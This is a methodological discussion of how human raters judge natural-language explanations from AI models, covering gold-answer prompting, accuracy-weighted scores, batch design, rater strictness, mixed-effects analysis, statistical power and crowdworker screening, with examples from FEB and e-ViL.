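Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 explain the gold answer, and hid the other options from raters, because raters in a pilot study were biased against explanations for answers they disagreed with. Rating only the explanations for correct predictions would have avoided this problem, but the researchers thought it might overestimate the quality of the explanations. It would also have excluded about half of their sample, since GPT-3 by itself answered only 127 of the 250 CommonsenseQA questions and 115 of the 250 SNLI pairs correctly. Putting the gold answer in the prompt let them collect an explanation for every item and compare GPT-3's explanations with human ones on the same 250 items from each dataset.

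The gold answers are sometimes hard to accept. One CommonsenseQA question asks what people sometimes do when they find a good deal, and the gold answer is "fight each other". The other options are to race cars, murder each other, believe in God or fear death. In an example for GPT-3's prompt, Wiegreffe and colleagues explained that shops have limited stock at sales and customers may quarrel over the same item. This is a good justification, but raters might well mark it down because the answer is odd if they were not instructed to treat that answer as correct.

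A rating under these instructions measures how well a text supports an answer that someone else supplied. The model made no decision of its own, so the rating can't measure how well it explains one. In practice a system has no gold answer, so users would see explanations of whatever the model predicted, including its mistakes. Wiegreffe and colleagues warned that explanations written in this way could lead to unwarranted trust in a system. Because the score also ignores accuracy, a model that answers half of the questions wrongly could score as well as one that answers all of them correctly.

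A model's explanation may also fail to support the answer the model was given. In one of the hard sentences in the study by Saha and colleagues, Helen was curious about how the ball broke the window, because the blank was hard. The gold answer is the window, since it is surprising that a hard window would break. GPT-3 wrote that if X is hard and Y isn't, Y is more likely to break when X hits it. This is true in general, but it supports choosing the ball.

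Wiegreffe and colleagues did not exclude explanations for questions that GPT-3 would have answered wrongly. Excluding them would have made little difference in their data, since raters accepted GPT-3's explanations about as often for those questions as for the ones it would have answered correctly. Saha and colleagues found that difficulty had a large effect, but they compared examples from the two ends of a ranking. GPT-3's accuracy on SNLI was 46%, not far above the 33% expected by chance, so a correct answer there is weak evidence that the question was easy. Excluding wrongly answered questions probably raises scores more when correctness is a better guide to difficulty.

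When a model is often wrong, it can matter a great deal whether it explains the true answer or its own prediction. Park and colleagues had PJ-X explain true answers in one run and its own predictions in another, then compared both sets with human explanations using BLEU-4. On VQA-X, the score was 19.8 for true answers and 19.5 for predictions. On a second dataset, where the model had to identify which of 397 activities a photograph showed, the score fell from 24.5 to 15.3. Some drop is unavoidable, because if the model wrongly predicts vacuuming, even a good explanation of that prediction will not resemble a human explanation of the real activity. Park and colleagues regarded the drop as a good sign because it showed that the explanations were consistent with the model's answers.

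### Including the wrong answers

A third option is to evaluate explanations of all the model's predictions. Researchers do this fairly often with automatic scores. *Uni-NLX* (2023) calls a score "filtered" if it covers only explanations of correct answers and "unfiltered" if it covers every explanation. *From Wrong To Right* (2023) reports filtered scores and separate scores for explanations of wrong answers, which is more informative than one unfiltered average.

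Human ratings have changed less. Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training*, gave unfiltered automatic scores in an appendix but kept the rule of showing raters 300 correct predictions. Raters preferred their model's explanations to the human ones on two of the three e-ViL datasets. This is an impressive result for 2022, but it applies only to questions the model answered correctly. That filter selected questions that suited the model, which gave its explanations an advantage over the human ones.

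Researchers who ask raters to judge wrong predictions must also decide what to tell them about the model's answer. Raters who treat the answer as correct can say whether the explanation supports it. Raters who know the answer is wrong may reject the explanation for that reason alone, which would bring back the problem from the pilot study. In one experiment, instead of asking for a rating, Park and colleagues showed people the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer, and asked whether the model had been right. Half of its answers were wrong. On VQA-X, people judged correctly in 70.0% of cases with PJ-X's explanations and in 57.5% without any. This measures how useful explanations are for spotting errors, which can't be measured using only correct predictions.

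### Multiplying plausibility by accuracy

The combined score that Kayser and colleagues reported brings wrong answers back into the result:

overall score = task accuracy × explanation score

The explanation score is the average plausibility for correct predictions. Multiplying it by task accuracy gives the average over all predictions, with every explanation of a wrong answer counted as zero. This product is meant to prevent a model from gaining an advantage by producing a few good explanations and neglecting the task. It corrects the ranking in the example of the easy and hard questions, where A would get 0.5 × 80 = 40 and B would get 70.

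FEB did not report this product, so the overall scores in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and plausibility. The table compares GPT-3 with the largest model that Marasović and colleagues trained, here called the 3B model.

| Dataset | 3B: accuracy | 3B: plausibility | 3B: overall | GPT-3: accuracy | GPT-3: plausibility | GPT-3: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 87.4 | 41.6 | 36.4 | 65.4 | 42.4 | 27.7 |
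| ECQA | 65.9 | 34.2 | 22.5 | 60.6 | 45.1 | 27.3 |
| ComVE | 89.0 | 33.4 | 29.7 | 74.0 | 42.2 | 31.2 |
| SBIC | 71.7 | 64.2 | 46.0 | 74.2 | 72.7 | 53.9 |

On e-SNLI, GPT-3 is slightly ahead on plausibility but almost nine points behind on the product. It has the same overall score as a 770-million-parameter model that had a plausibility of only 32.7 but an accuracy of 84.8%. GPT-3 stays ahead on the other three datasets, though on ComVE its lead shrinks from about nine points to one and a half.

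The e-SNLI figures are approximate because accuracy comes from ordinary test questions, while plausibility comes from a sample meant to contain equal numbers of each label, and a model's correct predictions may not be spread so evenly. GPT-3's sample may not have been balanced either, since its plausibility scores of 27.1 for entailment, 66.0 for neutral and 43.8 for contradiction average 45.6, not the reported 42.4. Because of the cost, the team gave GPT-3 only 18 test questions per split instead of 350, so it may not always have answered two neutral pairs correctly. Using 45.6 would give it an overall score of 29.8, still well behind the 3B model. The reported 0.8-point lead on plausibility, however, means very little because each of the two scores has a standard error of about 2.

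The result also depends on giving explanations for wrong answers a zero. If raters had judged those explanations too, and had given both models the same average for them, that average would have to be above 39 for GPT-3 to overtake the 3B model. That is nearly as high as the models' scores for correct answers. Such a high average seems unlikely if raters know the right label, but less so if they are told to accept the model's label.

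### Differences between labels

An average over labels can hide large differences between them, as GPT-3's results on SBIC showed. The table gives the plausibility scores in FEB for each label of e-SNLI and SBIC.

| Explanations by | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Offensive post | Inoffensive post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 15.6 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 21.4 | 94.6 |
| 770-million-parameter model | 27.3 | 33.9 | 36.8 | 27.2 | 96.5 |
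| 3B model | 27.1 | 46.8 | 50.9 | 33.8 | 94.6 |
| GPT-3 | 27.1 | 66.0 | 43.8 | 52.6 | 92.7 |
| People | 63.5 | 87.9 | 82.5 | 64.9 | 94.7 |

On SBIC, the smallest model has an overall plausibility of 58.0, which is higher than GPT-3's score on any of the other three datasets. The human score on SBIC is 79.8. Most of the model's score comes from inoffensive posts, for which it only had to learn the stock sentence. On offensive posts, where it had to explain what was wrong, it scored 21.4, about a third of the human score on those posts.

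The 58.0 also depends on using equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive posts. With four offensive posts for every inoffensive one, the same explanations would have averaged 36. Balancing makes models comparable, but the balanced average is no more a model's true plausibility than an average over another mix would be. Balancing also halves the differences between models when one label is trivial to explain, so GPT-3 leads the smallest model by about 15 points overall but by 31 on offensive posts.

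In e-SNLI, GPT-3 and the 3B model nearly tied overall, but GPT-3's explanations were 19 points more plausible for neutral pairs, and the 3B model's were 7 points more plausible for contradictions. These differences are more useful than the overall averages to a researcher who wants to improve either model.

For entailment, however, scores stop rising after the 770-million-parameter model, and human explanations also score comparatively low. Kayser and colleagues cite a similar pattern from the original e-SNLI study, in which 19.6% of the human explanations for entailment contained errors, compared with 7.3% for neutral pairs and 9.4% for contradictions. One of their examples shows the difficulty. The first sentence says that a mother stands in a kitchen holding a small baby, and the second says that a mother is holding a small baby. The worker explained that one is the same as the other,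 and it is hard to think of a better explanation.

In building e-SNLI-VE, Kayser and colleagues removed pairs whose sentences were too similar. In a sample they checked by hand, this lowered the share of poor explanations for entailment from 28.3% to 24.1%. The filtering makes the dataset better for training, but it also removes some of the pairs that are hardest to explain, so a model may score higher for plausibility on the filtered dataset without writing better explanations.

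## How batches are built and how models are compared across them

Researchers divide the explanations they want rated among workers. Each *e-ViL* HIT had ten questions about images. For each question, the worker picked one of three answers, then rated two explanations of the correct answer. One explanation came from the dataset and the other from a model, but the screen didn't show which was which. Each HIT therefore produced 20 ratings. Marasović and colleagues used nearly the same layout for FEB, with text in place of images.

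Both teams included explanations from only one model in each batch so that they could not influence how raters saw another model's. But this meant that different people rated different models at different times. If one group of raters was stricter, the model they rated got a lower score, regardless of the quality of its explanations.

### What each part of a HIT guards against

Raters answered the task question first so that they would think about the image before reading the explanations. Their answers also expose people who click at random, since a guesser would get all ten right only about once in 59,000 attempts. The e-ViL form rejected HITs with too many wrong answers. The limit was probably two, because the smallest contribution from any rater was 16 ratings, which is what remains of a single HIT after two wrongly answered questions are dropped. Even with two errors allowed, a guesser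 would pass only about once in 300 attempts.

Discarding the ratings for wrongly answered questions left some explanations in *e-ViL* with only one or two ratings instead of three. The study should have produced 21,600 ratings (4 models × 3 datasets × 300 questions × 3 raters × 2 explanations), but *e-ViL* ended up with 19,194. Wrong answers probably account for most of the missing 11%.

In FEB, raters who disagreed with the gold label had to switch to it before they could submit, so they ended up judging an explanation of an answer they had just rejected. Honest disagreement can be common in this kind of data. When three e-ViL researchers labeled 100 pairs from e-SNLI-VE, all three agreed on only 54. Discarding the ratings of people who disagree seems better than making them change their answer.

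Marasović and colleagues had good reason to drop the task question for ECQA, where several answers are often likely. But this removed a check that raters had read the question, and raters agreed least on ECQA.

The e-ViL form checked for contradictory replies, such as a yes combined with a shortcoming. These checks stopped only some careless clicking, because a rater who answers yes 20 times and never ticks a shortcoming passes them. The researchers also tried to find such raters afterwards by checking whether raters varied their answers and whether they rated the gold explanations favorably. This extra filtering barely changed the scores, so the researchers didn't use it.

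Both protocols hid the source of each explanation, because raters might favor one they knew a person had written or mark down one they knew came from a machine. Researchers also need to vary the order of explanations on the screen, because raters would notice within a few questions if the gold explanation always came first.

### Anchoring and the single-model batch

In these studies, anchoring means that a rater's judgment of one explanation shifts because of others they have seen. The e-ViL researchers worried that raters would favor a model because they had just seen poor explanations from another one. Marasović and colleagues worried about the opposite, that raters would score a weak model lower when it appeared alongside a strong one. Either way, a model's score would depend on which other models were in the study. That is a serious problem for a benchmark, because later teams will want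 to add newer models.

Raters who see only one model still need a standard to judge it by, and the gold explanations provide the same one for every model. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) provides some evidence that this helps. Workers' judgments improved when they saw a model's text alongside human-written references, which let them calibrate their ratings. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) recommends calibrating raters another way, by training them with examples before they start.

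The gold explanations are a common reference only within one dataset. In e-ViL, they averaged 84.5 on VQA-X but 76.2 on e-SNLI-VE. A generated explanation of the same quality may therefore have looked worse on VQA-X, where the gold explanation beside it was usually rated higher, so comparing a model's scores across datasets is less reliable.

*TuringAdvice* (2020) asked workers to compare the helpfulness of a model's advice and the top-rated Reddit advice, without telling them which was which. Raters in e-ViL and FEB instead rated the model's explanation and the human reference separately. In *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), each HIT contained one story prompt or news article, with the texts from every generation method and the human reference in random order. A strict rater then lowers all the scores together, but this design does not prevent anchoring.

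The best evidence against single-model batches comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected error annotations from professional translators for 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems. Three translators rated each output, which let the researchers simulate smaller studies by drawing different subsets of the ratings and check how often two studies with the same design agreed. Two studies counted as agreeing only if every significant difference in the first had the same direction in the second. For English-German, studies agreed about twice as often when one person rated all the systems' translations of a document as when translations were assigned without that rule.

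A single-model batch is even further from the recommended design than an unrestricted assignment, because a rater may see only one system instead of the mixture that most raters see under an unrestricted assignment.

However, a stable ranking can still be wrong. If a mediocre model always looks worse next to an excellent one, every repetition of the study will have the same bias. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the variance of a ranking could move it away from the true one. Their raters were also experts who marked specific errors, and crowd workers choosing between weak yes and weak no may be easier to sway. In practice, one person can rate all the models' explanations of a question only if all the models answered it correctly, and the samples in e-ViL and FEB overlapped only partly.

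Riley and colleagues also tested a looser rule, under which each rater gets equally many outputs from every system, but possibly for different documents. This also improved stability a great deal, though generally less than the stricter rule. Researchers could follow the looser rule without mixing models within a HIT by asking each rater to complete one HIT per model, in random order. Some anchoring would carry over from one HIT to the next, but that seems acceptable because a strict rater would lower every model's score by a similar amount.

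The head-to-head comparisons by Wiegreffe and colleagues avoid the problem of annotators differing in strictness, since the same person sees both explanations and picks one. But they become expensive as the number of models grows. Comparing four models and the gold explanations with one another takes ten sets of comparisons, and a fifth model adds five more. With single-model batches, a new model needs only one new batch per dataset.

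### When one batch is stricter

In FEB, the raters for each of the four models also rated gold explanations, so each dataset had four gold scores. The main results table gives only their average. For e-SNLI this is 77.4, which might come from four scores close to 77 or from scores between 70 and 85. The standard error of 1.6 is also an average over the batches. If each batch had a standard error of about that size, two gold scores would rarely differ by more than about 4.5 points by chance. With the four separate scores, a reader could look for larger differences, which would suggest that some raters were stricter than others.

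Suppose model A scores 60 in a batch where the gold explanations score 80. The same raters would have given model B 65, but B goes to a stricter group. The table shows two ways that group could be strict.

| | Model A | Model B, same raters as A | Model B, raters strict about everything | Model B, raters strict about gaps in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated explanations | 60 | 65 | 55 | 55 |
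| Gold explanations | 80 | 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Difference from gold | −20 | −15 | −15 | −23 |

Suppose model B is truly five points better than model A, but B's batch has stricter raters, who lower its score by ten points. A then appears to be five points ahead. If the strict raters take ten points off every explanation, the gold score in that batch also falls by ten, and subtracting each batch's gold score from the model's score puts B five points ahead again. But if they object mainly to explanations that skip a step, and few of the gold explanations do, the gold score might fall by only two points. A would then still be three points ahead after the subtraction.

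The correction can also fail when raters are equally strict. Raters see only correct predictions, so B's sample may contain different questions from A's, and the gold explanations for those questions may be worse. Subtracting the gold score then favors B because its gold explanations are poorly written. Some of this advantage may be fair, if the gold explanations are worse because the questions are harder to explain.

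Subtraction also adds noise. Suppose each average has a standard error of two points, which is typical of FEB, and the errors are unrelated. The gap between two models then has a standard error of 2.8 points before the correction and 4 points after it. On these assumptions, the correction reduces the expected squared error only if the batches differ in strictness by more than about 2.8 points.

Another way to use the gold explanations is the comparative score in *e-ViL*, which gives an explanation 1 if a rater liked it at least as much as the gold one. The table shows this score next to the ordinary mean. RVT is the model from the 2020 study of visual reasoning, and FME is a model designed to base its explanations on the same parts of the image as its answers.

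| Dataset and score | e-UG | RVT | PJ-X | FME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X, mean | 71.5 | 67.1 | 65.4 | 63.2 |
| VQA-X, comparative | 74.9 | 67.9 | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| e-SNLI-VE, mean | 68.9 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 58.5 |
| e-SNLI-VE, comparative | 71.8 | 60.8 | 59.5 | 60.2 |
| VCR, mean | 65.1 | 61.8 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| VCR, comparative | 67.9 | 60.3 | 49.8 | 59.9 |

On e-SNLI-VE, PJ-X drops from second place to last. The three weaker models are within about a point of each other on both scores, which is too close to rank them on this dataset. e-UG leads on all three datasets, and differences in strictness between batches are unlikely to explain that. If those differences alone decided which model came first, the same model would lead on all three datasets only about one time in 16.

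### A few raters do much of the work

Mechanical Turk let workers complete as many HITs as they liked unless a requester set a limit. In e-ViL, the median rater gave 34 ratings, the equivalent of about two HITs. The average was 82.1, and the busiest rater gave 1,244 of the 19,194 ratings, about 6.5%.

A rater with a 6.5% share overall can have a much larger share of one batch. A batch of 300 questions made 30 HITs, and a worker could do each HIT once, so one person could supply a third of the batch's ratings, or up to 600. The busiest rater must have worked on at least three batches to reach 1,244 ratings. If someone who supplies a third of a batch is 15 points stricter than the other raters, the model's score falls by five points, which is more than e-UG's lead over RVT on VQA-X or VCR.

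The spread of workloads shows how much the imbalance matters overall. The e-ViL averages imply about 234 raters, and the standard deviation of their workloads was 170.1. If every rater has a personal level of strictness, the number of equally busy raters who would average out those differences just as well is

234 / (1 + (170.1 / 82.1)²) ≈ 44

So for this purpose, 234 unequal raters are worth about 44 equal ones, spread over 12 batches.

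Smaller studies can have a handful of raters. Wiegreffe and colleagues, who reported these numbers for every experiment, had between 7 and 19 people in each 750-HIT study. When they collected ratings of ECQA's explanations on separate attributes, 19 people took part and the median person completed 7 HITs. At least ten raters thus did 7 or fewer, so the other nine must have done more than 90% of the HITs.

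The obvious remedy is to cap the number of annotations each worker can give. *Style Over Substance* (2023) describes a comparison of chatbot answers with a cap of 20, in which 377 people gave an average of 14 annotations each. A cap slows a study down because the fastest workers soon have to stop. It also means that most raters are still new to the task when they finish.

Riley and colleagues tested whether equal workloads make rankings more stable. Equal workloads were better for English-German, but very unequal ones were better for English-Chinese. They attribute the difference to the English-Chinese raters, who disagreed more about single documents but agreed more about the overall ranking, so a study that relied mostly on a few of them reached much the same result whichever ones it used. They still recommend equal workloads, along with training and clear guidelines to reduce differences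 between raters. This advice seems right for crowd workers, because a researcher can't know in advance that the busiest ones will be typical.

### Separating the effects of models, items and raters

Three people who rate the same explanation are reacting to the same text, so their ratings tend to be similar. Ratings by the same person are also related, since a lenient rater is lenient throughout. An analysis that treats every rating as independent will therefore make differences between models look more certain than they are.

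Marasović and colleagues dealt with half of this problem by averaging the three ratings of each explanation, so their standard errors reflect 360 explanations instead of 1,080 ratings. But averaging doesn't account for the same raters scoring many explanations. Suppose raters' strictness has a standard deviation of 10 points and eight people share a batch equally. Their strictness alone gives the model's average a standard error of 10/√8, or 3.5 points, no matter how many explanations they rate. If a separate group of eight raters scores each of two models, differences in strictness give the gap between the models a standard error of 5 points.

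A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of dependence at once. A simple version for plausibility ratings is

*y*ₘᵢᵣ = μ + βₘ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵣ + εₘᵢᵣ

Here *y*ₘᵢᵣ is the rating that rater *r* gives to the explanation from source *m* for item *i*, where an item is one question with its answer. The overall average is μ. The term βₘ, which the researcher wants to know, is the quality of the source (one of the models or the gold explanations). The other terms are *u*ᵢ, how easy the item is to explain; *v*ᵣ, how lenient the rater is; and εₘᵢᵣ, whatever remains. Statisticians call β a fixed effect because the researcher cares about these particular models. They call *u* and *v* random effects because the items and raters are a sample from many possible ones, and the analysis estimates how much they vary.

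Every rater also rates gold explanations, and those ratings are used to estimate how lenient each rater is. If raters saw only one model each and no gold explanations, there would be no way to tell whether a low score came from a bad model or a strict group of raters. The analysis corrects almost fully for the leniency of someone with hundreds of ratings, but less for someone with only a few, whose apparent strictness may be luck. Subtracting a batch's gold score is a cruder version of the same correction.

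The equation still assumes that a strict rater is equally strict about every source, which was false in the last column of the invented example. Researchers can relax this assumption by adding terms that let each rater's leniency and each item's difficulty vary by source, but estimating these terms requires more data.

A popular shortcut is to standardize each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. Riley and colleagues weakly recommend it, since it helped most in studies that didn't follow their other recommendations. It would be a mistake in a single-model batch without gold explanations, because subtracting the rater's average would also remove the model's quality from the scores. If the batch has equal numbers of gold and generated explanations, the subtraction turns the average generated score into half the difference between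 the generated and gold averages, so it amounts to another form of the gold correction.

e-ViL tested its results with three kinds of mixed-effects model. The table shows each one's random effects and the resulting *p*-values. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two explanation models were equally good.

| What the analysis predicts | Random effects | e-UG against each other model | RVT against PJ-X |
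|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Dataset | *p* < 0.001 | *p* = 0.007 |
| Ordered answers from no to yes | Dataset | *p* < 0.001 | Not compared |
| Whether the rating at least equals the gold one | Dataset, rater | *p* < 0.001 | *p* = 0.011 |

The last analysis is the most convincing because it uses the individual ratings, allows for differences between raters, and compares each generated explanation with the gold one that the same person had just judged. In this analysis, no other difference between two models was significant. When the researchers added the gold explanations as another source, every model was significantly worse than people.

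None of the three analyses includes a term for the item. The omission probably matters little for e-UG, whose lead is clear, but it may make the *p*-values for RVT and PJ-X somewhat too small or too large.

### How large a study needs to be

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives an example in which 65% of all people prefer one dialogue system to another. A study with 100 people would find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, while one with 25 people would find it only about 30% of the time.

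Significant differences in a small study are also exaggerated. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) have to choose the same system for the preference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Every significant result in favor of the better system would therefore overstate the true 65%. If researchers publish mainly their significant results, many published differences will be too large.

Card and colleagues found 41 papers from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing, that used human ratings to compare a new model with the best earlier one. The papers contained 117 such comparisons. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and in 57% each item had three ratings. To find out what differences such a design can detect, Card and colleagues estimated how much items and raters vary in several large datasets, then simulated thousands of ratings. With the variation found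 in most of those datasets, 100 items and three raters give adequate power only for differences of about 20 points or more on a 100-point scale. Even with less variation, detecting a five-point difference among 100 items requires ten or more ratings per item.

A survey by van der Lee and colleagues, cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), also found a median of 100 texts per human evaluation. Only 23% of the surveyed papers reported a statistical analysis of the results.

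e-ViL and FEB use 300 or more explanations per model and dataset, which is too few to separate models with close scores. In FEB, the gap between GPT-3 and the 3B model on e-SNLI has a standard error of about 3 points. A difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 8.5 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected. On ECQA the detectable difference is about 6 points, well below GPT-3's lead of 10.9. Detecting a three-point difference on e-SNLI would take about eight times as many explanations, or 2,900 per model. These figures leave out differences between raters and batches, so the true requirements are higher.

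Card and colleagues recommend larger samples, and in particular more workers per item. Riley and colleagues recommend only one rating per item. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Riley and colleagues assumed a fixed budget, in which a second rating of one item means giving up another item. If a study has *N* ratings in total and *k* for each explanation, and everything else is equal, the variance of a model's average is

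(*k*·*S*² + *E*²) / *N*

where *S* is how much explanations truly differ in quality and *E* is how much single ratings of the same explanation differ, both as standard deviations. A larger *k* always makes this worse. With 900 ratings, *S* = 30 and *E* = 25, three ratings for each of 300 explanations give a standard error of 1.9 points, while single ratings of 900 explanations give 1.3.

Single ratings are therefore the efficient choice for someone who only wants to rank models. Most of the studies described so far also had other aims. A researcher needs several ratings per explanation to measure agreement, to require unanimous approval, or to train a filter on individual explanations. An accurate score for a single item can require many more than three ratings. Riley and colleagues cite a 2015 study of crowd workers rating translations, which found that each item needed at least 15 ratings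 for the scores to match the true scores well.

Small human studies are still common, often as a check on automatic scores. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), nine raters made 300 valid comparisons between short excerpts from 12 language models and one collection of real texts. The real texts came third. These 13 sources form 78 possible pairs, so each pair was compared fewer than four times on average. Each source appeared in about 46 comparisons, which gives its share of wins a standard error of about seven percentage points. The researchers treat the ranking as a rough check of direction, which is about as much as 300 comparisons can support.

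### Repeating a human evaluation

Repeating a study with another group of raters is the surest way to find out whether its ranking depends on the first group, but this is often impossible. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) searched for published human evaluations of language systems that they could repeat in a coordinated project. Only 13% of the papers had few enough obstacles to repetition and enough obtainable information. The team then found flaws in all but one of the experiments they selected.

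Much of the missing information is basic. Of the experiments Card and colleagues examined, 34% did not report the number of ratings per item and 28% did not report the number of workers. Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers on generating stories, poems and similar texts, and found that the vast majority left out crucial details of their Mechanical Turk tasks. Howcroft and colleagues called for standard definitions and evaluation sheets in 2020, but continued concern about under-reporting prompted another large analysis, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026).

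The e-ViL and FEB teams both published their rating forms, so another team could show new raters the same questions in the same layout. Card and colleagues ask researchers to share anonymized raw ratings. These ratings are especially valuable for single-model batches, because anyone could then compute each batch's gold score and fit a model with terms for items and raters. Now that Mechanical Turk has closed, a new batch would need workers from another platform, and the gold explanations would be the main way to compare their ratings with the scores from 2021.

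## Recruiting, screening and paying raters

Wiegreffe and colleagues accepted only workers in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK or the US who had more than 5,000 approved HITs and an approval rate above 98%. They excluded anyone on a block list from their earlier studies. Eligible workers then had to pass a paid exam before they could rate explanations. Both the screening and the pay affect who does the rating, and therefore whose opinions a plausibility score represents.

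### Location and work history

Wiegreffe and colleagues used the five countries as a proxy for good English, which they admit is a broad assumption and probably not the best one. They add that other researchers they know who opened their tasks to more countries often still found over 90% of their annotators in the US or Canada, because of how Mechanical Turk paid workers. *Managed by code* (2023), a report by the worker-led advocacy group Turkopticon, explains part of this. Amazon paid workers in some countries only in gift cards. One such worker, who had completed more than 210,000 approved HITs, was buying Amazon products for relatives and friends in exchange for cash.

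A 98% approval-rate filter keeps out some careful workers who once met a bad requester. A worker needs 49 approved HITs for every rejected one to reach 98%, and 99 to reach 99%. Requesters could reject everything a worker had sent them, and Turkopticon, an advocacy group, quotes a worker who fell to 96% after losing 57 HITs this way. That implies about 1,370 approved HITs at the time. The worker would then need roughly 1,400 more approvals, without another rejection, to get back to 98%, and 4,300 to get back to 99%, which would take about 71 hours at one minute per HIT. The group's testimonies don't show how common such cases were, but any worker with the same record would need as many approvals to recover.

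Requiring 5,000 approved HITs selects raters who are very used to reading short texts quickly. At a minute per HIT, they have done more than 80 hours of small online tasks. They may well be more reliable than newcomers, but they are probably less like the ordinary readers the explanations are meant for.

Looser filters can work if the task contains checks. When e-ViL had workers relabel part of e-SNLI-VE and write new explanations, it required an approval rate of only 90% and accepted workers from any country. It hid one question with a known answer in each set of ten and gave every set to three workers. The 2,060 workers did about two sets each. e-ViL checked 100 of the resulting explanations and scored their relevance at 83.5%. This is only indirect evidence about raters, because writing explanations is a different job from rating them.

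For a higher fee, Amazon also let requesters restrict tasks to workers with its "Masters" qualification, which it gave to those its software identified as excellent. Amazon never explained the criteria. Turkopticon had not heard of anyone receiving the qualification since 2019. If Amazon had stopped awarding it, a study that required Masters in 2021 was recruiting from a pool that could shrink but not grow. Turkopticon recommended that requesters instead screen workers by approval rate and number of completed HITs, or set their own test.

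### An exam marked against the researchers' answers

Wiegreffe and colleagues paid workers $2.25 to take an exam of three HITs like those in their study of separate attributes. The exam had 9 to 18 questions, because some were follow-ups that depended on earlier answers.

Seventeen people took the exam in the first round. Their answers matched the researchers' on 5 to 14 questions, with a median of 11. Since some questions were difficult or ambiguous, the researchers read the answers and decided individually who should pass. They then found that a pass mark of 11 would have given much the same result, and used it in later rounds.

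A pass mark of 11 out of 18 is not very strict. The questions had between two and four options, so someone who answered at random would get almost eight right on average and pass about one time in eleven. Nobody matched the researchers on more than 14 questions, so some were probably matters of opinion.

Wiegreffe and colleagues left the meaning of "relevant" up to raters, but the exam gave credit for judging relevance as the researchers did. This is a problem for a study of plausibility because workers with other standards were more likely to fail, and the ratings leave out the views of those who failed.

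Workers who disagree with researchers are often not mistaken. In a check of the e-SNLI-VE labels, the e-ViL researchers disagreed with the workers on 18 examples. They judged 12 of these to be ambiguous and only six to be workers' errors.

An exam can select strongly for raters who share the researchers' taste. Suppose that 12 of the 18 questions have clear answers, which every candidate gets right 70% of the time, and that the other six depend on taste. Half of the candidates share the researchers' taste and match them on 70% of those six questions, while the other half match them on 30%. With a pass mark of 11, about 86% of the like-minded candidates and 44% of the others pass, so two thirds of those who pass share the researchers' taste, up from half of all candidates. If like-minded raters would accept 70% of a model's explanations and the others 40%, the exam raises the model's score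 for the same explanations from 55% to about 60%.

The researchers had also written the better examples in GPT-3's prompt, so they influenced both the style of the explanations and the choice of raters. Raters compared two GPT-3 explanations, one prompted with the researchers' examples and one with examples from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of judgments for each outcome.

| Source of the crowd-written examples | Researchers' examples preferred | Tie | Crowd-written examples preferred |
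|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 79.6 | 13.5 | 6.9 |
| ECQA | 74.7 | 9.5 | 15.9 |
| e-SNLI | 42.4 | 26.8 | 30.8 |

Shared taste can hardly explain the result on CoS-E, where many of the crowd-written explanations are barely sentences. The lead on e-SNLI is only about 12 points, so the choice of raters might matter there.

An exam can still be useful. Wiegreffe and colleagues set another one for the sentence-pair task, with eight questions, a pass mark of seven and a payment of $1.25. They reasoned that people can't judge an explanation if they don't understand the task. If each question offered the usual three labels, someone guessing would pass only about once in 390 attempts, so this exam was much better at keeping guessers out. It also tested knowledge of the task, which depends less on taste. Researchers could likewise mark an exam on explanations by counting only questions whose answers they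 can defend to a stranger, such as whether a text merely repeats the question. They could also pay some people who failed the exam to rate a sample of explanations. If their ratings resemble those of the people who passed, the exam has probably not selected for taste.

### Lay raters and experts

Most of the studies described so far used crowd workers, but *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) also used specialists. Its raters were five people without expertise, hired through Prolific, another platform for online work, and five researchers who had each published at least one paper on explainable AI.

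The explanations concerned an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows. The team's method finds the artificial neurons that most influenced the classifier's decision, describes what each one detects, and uses GPT-4 to turn the descriptions into text. A typical explanation is that the classifier chose "lakeside" because it detected water in the lower half of the image and mountains in the upper. The study compared this method with SAT, which writes a caption for the image, and NLX-GPT, a model that answers questions about images and explains its answers. Each person rated 30 explanations from 1 to 5.

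| Criterion | Experts: SAT | Experts: NLX-GPT | Experts: new method | Lay: SAT | Lay: NLX-GPT | Lay: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 4.70 | 4.12 | 4.64 | 3.64 | 2.80 | 3.70 |
| Easy to understand | 4.94 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 3.70 | 2.88 | 3.24 |
| Convincing | 2.16 | 2.28 | 3.44 | 2.00 | 2.22 | 2.70 |
| Gives insight into the decision | 1.74 | 2.14 | 3.40 | 2.14 | 2.28 | 2.94 |
| Overall quality | 2.12 | 2.40 | 3.46 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 2.54 |

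Experts and lay raters ranked the three methods in the same order for how convincing they were, but the gaps between methods differed in size. The new method led NLX-GPT by 1.16 points among experts and by 0.48 among lay raters. Experts gave higher scores than lay raters except on insight into the decision, where they rated SAT and NLX-GPT lower.

Experts know that a caption describes the picture and gives no information about the classifier, so they may have rated SAT lower for that reason. Lay raters could easily mistake a fluent caption for a reason for the classifier's decision. If the experts did rate SAT lower for this, they were partly judging whether a text was the right kind of explanation, which makes their ratings less like a reader's plain reaction and more like an opinion about faithfulness.

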